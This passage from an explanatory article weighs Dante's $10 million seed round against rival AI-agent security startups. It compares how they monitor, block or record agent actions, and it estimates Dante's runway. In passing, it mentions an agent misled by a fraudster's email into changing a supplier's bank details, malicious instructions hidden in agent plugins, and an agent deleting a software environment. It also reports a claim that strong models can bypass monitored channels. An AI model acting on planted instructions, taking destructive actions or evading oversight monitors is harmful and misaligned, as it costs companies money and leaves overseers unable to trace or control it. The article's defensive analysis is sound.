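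Smaller seed rounds make a fairer comparison. Capsule raised $7 million (Ynet, *Capsule Security targets fast-growing AI agent security gap*), Arrakis raised $8 million (CTech, *Former Palantir and Torq veterans raise $8 million Seed*), and Bloom raised $20 million (Adebayo, 2026, *Bloom Security lands $20 million seed*). Excluding Dante's, the table has seven pure seed rounds, including these three. Their median is $11 million, so Dante's $10 million round is ordinary for its stage.

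The field is also getting more crowded. Pretxt, Vero and Dante all announced funding within eight days. Pretxt, whose software supervises agents in real time, launched with $5 million on 17 November (Wheatley (2026), in *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*).

### What each approach would do for Maya's employer

If Dante's product works as described, it would give the furniture company a trace of the 10:42 change and the name of someone to call.

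Rig starts with the problem of the borrowed login. Its software maps the identities and permissions across a company's cloud services, networks, login systems and devices, then tries to determine who or what is acting through each one, according to ynet Global. That would show whether Maya or an agent changed the bank details, but not whose idea the change was.

NewCore wants agents to have identities of their own instead of borrowing logins. It argues that existing login systems serve human users and cope badly with agents that a company can create in seconds (Wheatley, 2026, *NewCore launches security-first identities for AI agents*). NewCore's identities wouldn't cover an unregistered agent like Maya's. An approved agent can also be an impostor. *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes criminals who get into companies' systems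 by imitating agents.

AIR's firewall checks the plugins, tool servers and "skills" (packages of instructions for particular jobs) that an agent uses, looking for malicious instructions and excessive permissions (Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). This could stop an employee from installing a malicious add-on. The fraudster in Maya's case used an ordinary email, so a check on add-ons would probably have missed it.

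Mint blocks risky actions as they happen and uses its own AI models to separate routine activity from threats, according to *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could have blocked the change of bank details if it had found the agent and the security team had written a suitable rule.

These products overlap more than their advertising suggests. SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026) lists "attribution" among Neo's functions, which may well mean linking agents to the people who use them. Arrakis argues that companies need to look beyond who has access and examine what AI systems do once inside, which is close to Lipsker's line about security and its keys. Dante is unusual among these firms for its emphasis on a named owner, though not for the idea of recording what agents do.

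### Where to watch an agent

The sellers disagree about where the software should sit. According to Bipsiq's *Ultra Security Raises $10 Million in Seed Funding* (2026), Ultra places its product between agents and the outside systems they use, so the product can inspect requests before they reach, say, the accounting system. By default, it keeps activity records on the user's machine. This protects Maya's privacy better than a central store would, but a security team investigating her agent would want a copy that she and the agent couldn't alter.

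Neo's chief executive, Nick Warner, considers such chokepoints obsolete. He argues in *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents* (Gerut, 2026) that the strongest models can operate a computer directly and bypass any monitored channel. Neo therefore installs a sensor on the machine where a person and an AI tool interact.

Warner also rejects the older method of learning what is normal and flagging departures from it, arguing that software that can reason has no "normal". Rein uses this older method. *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how the company's software runs alongside each agent, analyses everything from the user's prompts to database access, and builds a baseline of the agent's behaviour.

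Warner's objection is convincing for a general assistant that summarises a contract and books flights on the same day, but weaker for an agent that does one job. If an invoice agent has read 5,000 invoices and never edited a supplier's record, its first edit is unusual however well the model reasons. But a baseline wouldn't have helped much on Maya's first morning with her agent, because there was no past behaviour to learn from.

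A sensor on the device misses the same agents as any search of laptops, so a buyer should ask each seller which agents its product can't detect.

### Blocking an action or recording it

Software that blocks an AI agent's actions can prevent harm, but it stops legitimate work when it blocks the wrong action. Recording the actions doesn't interrupt anyone, but a record helps only afterwards, and only if somebody acts on it.

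Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 changes a month, of which 5 are harmful. A blocking product stops 80% of the harmful changes and wrongly stops 0.5% of the others:

- Harmful changes stopped: 0.80 × 5 = 4
- Legitimate changes stopped: 0.005 × 9,995 ≈ 50
- Cost of the mistakes, at 20 minutes of staff time or $20 each: 50 × $20 = $1,000
- Cost per harmful change stopped: $1,000 / 4 = $250

On these invented figures, blocking is worthwhile if the average harmful change would cost more than $250. That would justify blocking changes like a diverted $18,000 invoice, but not a badly formatted meeting note. The calculation leaves out the price of the software and any costs beyond staff time, so the $20 figure is far too low if a wrongly blocked payment delays a timber delivery by two days.

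How quickly harm becomes final matters as much as its size. Someone who reads an alert the next morning can still save the timber supplier's payment. But deleting a software environment, as in Amazon's Kiro outage, does damage at once, and nobody can recall private data after an agent has sent it to a stranger. Blocking is most valuable for these fast and irreversible actions.

Koi, a product for controlling agents on employees' devices, can refuse an action or, less strictly, pause the agent until the user explicitly approves the action (Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security*). Pausing briefly delays a legitimate action instead of blocking it, but the user may approve a harmful one by reflex.

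Sellers say they have reduced the number of mistakes. SecurityBrief reports that Sweet Security reviews more than a billion events a day to learn what applications and agents are meant to do, and that the company says this lets it block actions without interrupting legitimate work. That volume doesn't measure how often it blocks something wrongly. Even one wrong block per million events would mean more than a thousand a day across its customers.

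Good records can make blocking more accurate, because software can assess an agent's action better when it also has access to the agent's task. Villamil (2026), in *Agentic AI security*, similarly describes using intent and visibility to cut false positives. OpenAI's guidance also combines preventive limits with review.

The best argument for Dante's approach may come from Anthropic, which makes agents itself. Its *Zero risk isn't the job* holds the person at the keyboard accountable when an employee runs an agent on a laptop. It describes a harder case, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems she isn't watching, and warns that ambiguous accountability "is how incidents become unexplainable". A block can stop one bad change of bank details, but a company would still need a record to find out why two agents attempted it and whether they will try again.

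The best argument against it comes from the chief executive of a rival, Vero. Elad Tessler says that heads of security have seen enough dashboards that show their teams what is wrong "and leave the work to them" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Vero Security raises $11M seed to police AI agents at work*). He has a blocking product to sell, but the staffing figures support him. In research by IANS and Artico Search that Vero cites, 65% of companies with revenue of at least $10 billion had someone leading AI security, but only 18% had made it a dedicated role. Someone with another full-time job may not read an alert on the morning it arrives. Dante partly addresses this by naming an owner, which spreads the work across the company, but owners can be short of time too, as in the case of Maya and her 12 agents.

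### Do Dante's rules block anything?

Dante hasn't said publicly whether its rules can stop an action, and neither Dina nor Orbach reports that they can.

Dante's account of its own experiment suggests that its tools can't block an agent's actions. The account doesn't mention the platform stopping any of the misled agents' actions, which Dante would have had good reason to report. The Next Web, which published Dina's article, also covered Vero six days earlier and Mint a week later, and both reports say plainly that the product blocks actions.

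Dante's product probably only records and alerts for now. This is an inference from the lack of any mention of blocking, and it could be wrong. Dante may have switched blocking off for the experiment, or may be building it. Adding it later would be a substantial job, because software that has to approve each action must be fast and always available, unlike software that only reads logs. A fault in the approval software could stop every agent in the company.

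### Competition from the companies that run logins and devices

Dante's most dangerous competitors may be large firms rather than other startups. Finding an agent requires access to a company's login system, laptops and business software, and several large firms already have that access.

Microsoft sells Entra and Agent 365, and its requirement that agents have a sponsor provides much of what Dante promises with its named owner. Okta, a login specialist, also sells a product for agents. CrowdStrike's Falcon software already runs on its customers' laptops and servers, where it looks for signs of an attack. Customers of these firms can add a feature to an existing contract, whereas buying from Dante requires a new security review and granting another set of powerful permissions.

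Large firms can also buy tools they haven't built. Stanciuc reports that Cisco bought Astrix Security this year. Tessler led product at Astrix before he co-founded Vero. CrowdStrike's investment fund has put money into Rig. The same large company can therefore be a startup's rival, its investor and eventually its buyer. A sale might suit Dante's founders and NFX well, but it would suit customers less if the new owner dropped support for competitors' agents.

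The startups reply that the large firms' tools are out of date. Bloom argues that the established software for protecting devices was not built to detect agents, the servers that connect them to tools, or browser extensions. Warner, who was chief operating officer of the device-security firm SentinelOne, says larger companies will find it hard to keep up. Both have an interest in saying so, and Koi, which belongs to the large security company Palo Alto Networks, is a counterexample. Its rules can already restrict what coding agents such as Cursor, Claude Code and Antigravity do with files, commands and network connections.

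### What a small independent firm could offer

A company's agents rarely all come from one supplier. SiliconANGLE cites a Gartner forecast that more than 40% of enterprise applications would have agent features by the end of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier. If Maya's email, accounting and purchasing software each have their own agent and log, somebody has to combine the records. A firm that sells none of these products has no reason to favour one of them. Capsule, for instance, supports agents built with Cursor, Claude Code, Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow and Salesforce, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Dante tested agents from four developers, which suggests that it aims to do the same.

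An outsider can also check the large firms' work. Before its launch, Capsule exposed vulnerabilities in Microsoft's and Salesforce's agent platforms. Microsoft has its own security researchers, but it gains less than Capsule from publicising a flaw in a Microsoft product. An outsider can likewise help explain an incident such as the Kiro outage, where an independent trace could have helped settle what the engineer had approved.

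Dante needs more than independence, because Okta doesn't depend on selling office agents either and has far more customers. Dante's best chance is probably to do one narrow job better than the large firms. It would have to find the right owner even for an agent that nobody registered, like Maya's, and support that finding with records from several suppliers' systems. If Dante could get this right most of the time, a company might pay for it in addition to Entra.

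A buyer would have to weigh this against the risk of depending on a firm less than a year old. The software would need access to sensitive records, and it might disappear if Dante ran out of money.

### How long would $10 million last?

Dante hasn't published its headcount or its spending, so what follows is only a rough estimate. Suppose it employs 25 people, and each costs $200,000 a year, including salary, taxes, equipment and a share of the office:

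25 × $200,000 = $5 million a year

$10 million / $5 million = 2 years

The money would last about two years before any revenue. The result depends mostly on how fast Dante hires:

| Staff | Cost a year | How long $10 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | $3 million | 3 years 4 months |
| 25 | $5 million | 2 years |
| 50 | $10 million | 1 year |

Twenty-five employees is plausible for a company of this kind. Rig, which raised $12 million, has grown to 20 employees. NewCore has more than 50, but with $66 million it could pay them for over six years at the same cost per employee.

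Early revenue would help only a little. Ten customers each paying $60,000 a year from the start would cut Dante's net spending to $4.4 million a year and make the money last about three months longer. Costs other than staff could cancel out that gain, particularly if the software uses language models to analyse long traces. The $5 million a year also has to pay for research, engineering, sales and support, in a market where Zenity has just raised 12.5 times as much as Dante (Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*).

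Startups usually seek new investment well before their money runs out, so on this estimate Dante would be trying to raise its next round by about spring 2028. By then it would need to show investors that paying customers had renewed, and preferably have an independent test of the product. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which Reuters linked to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. If investors are still nervous, that round could be harder to raise.
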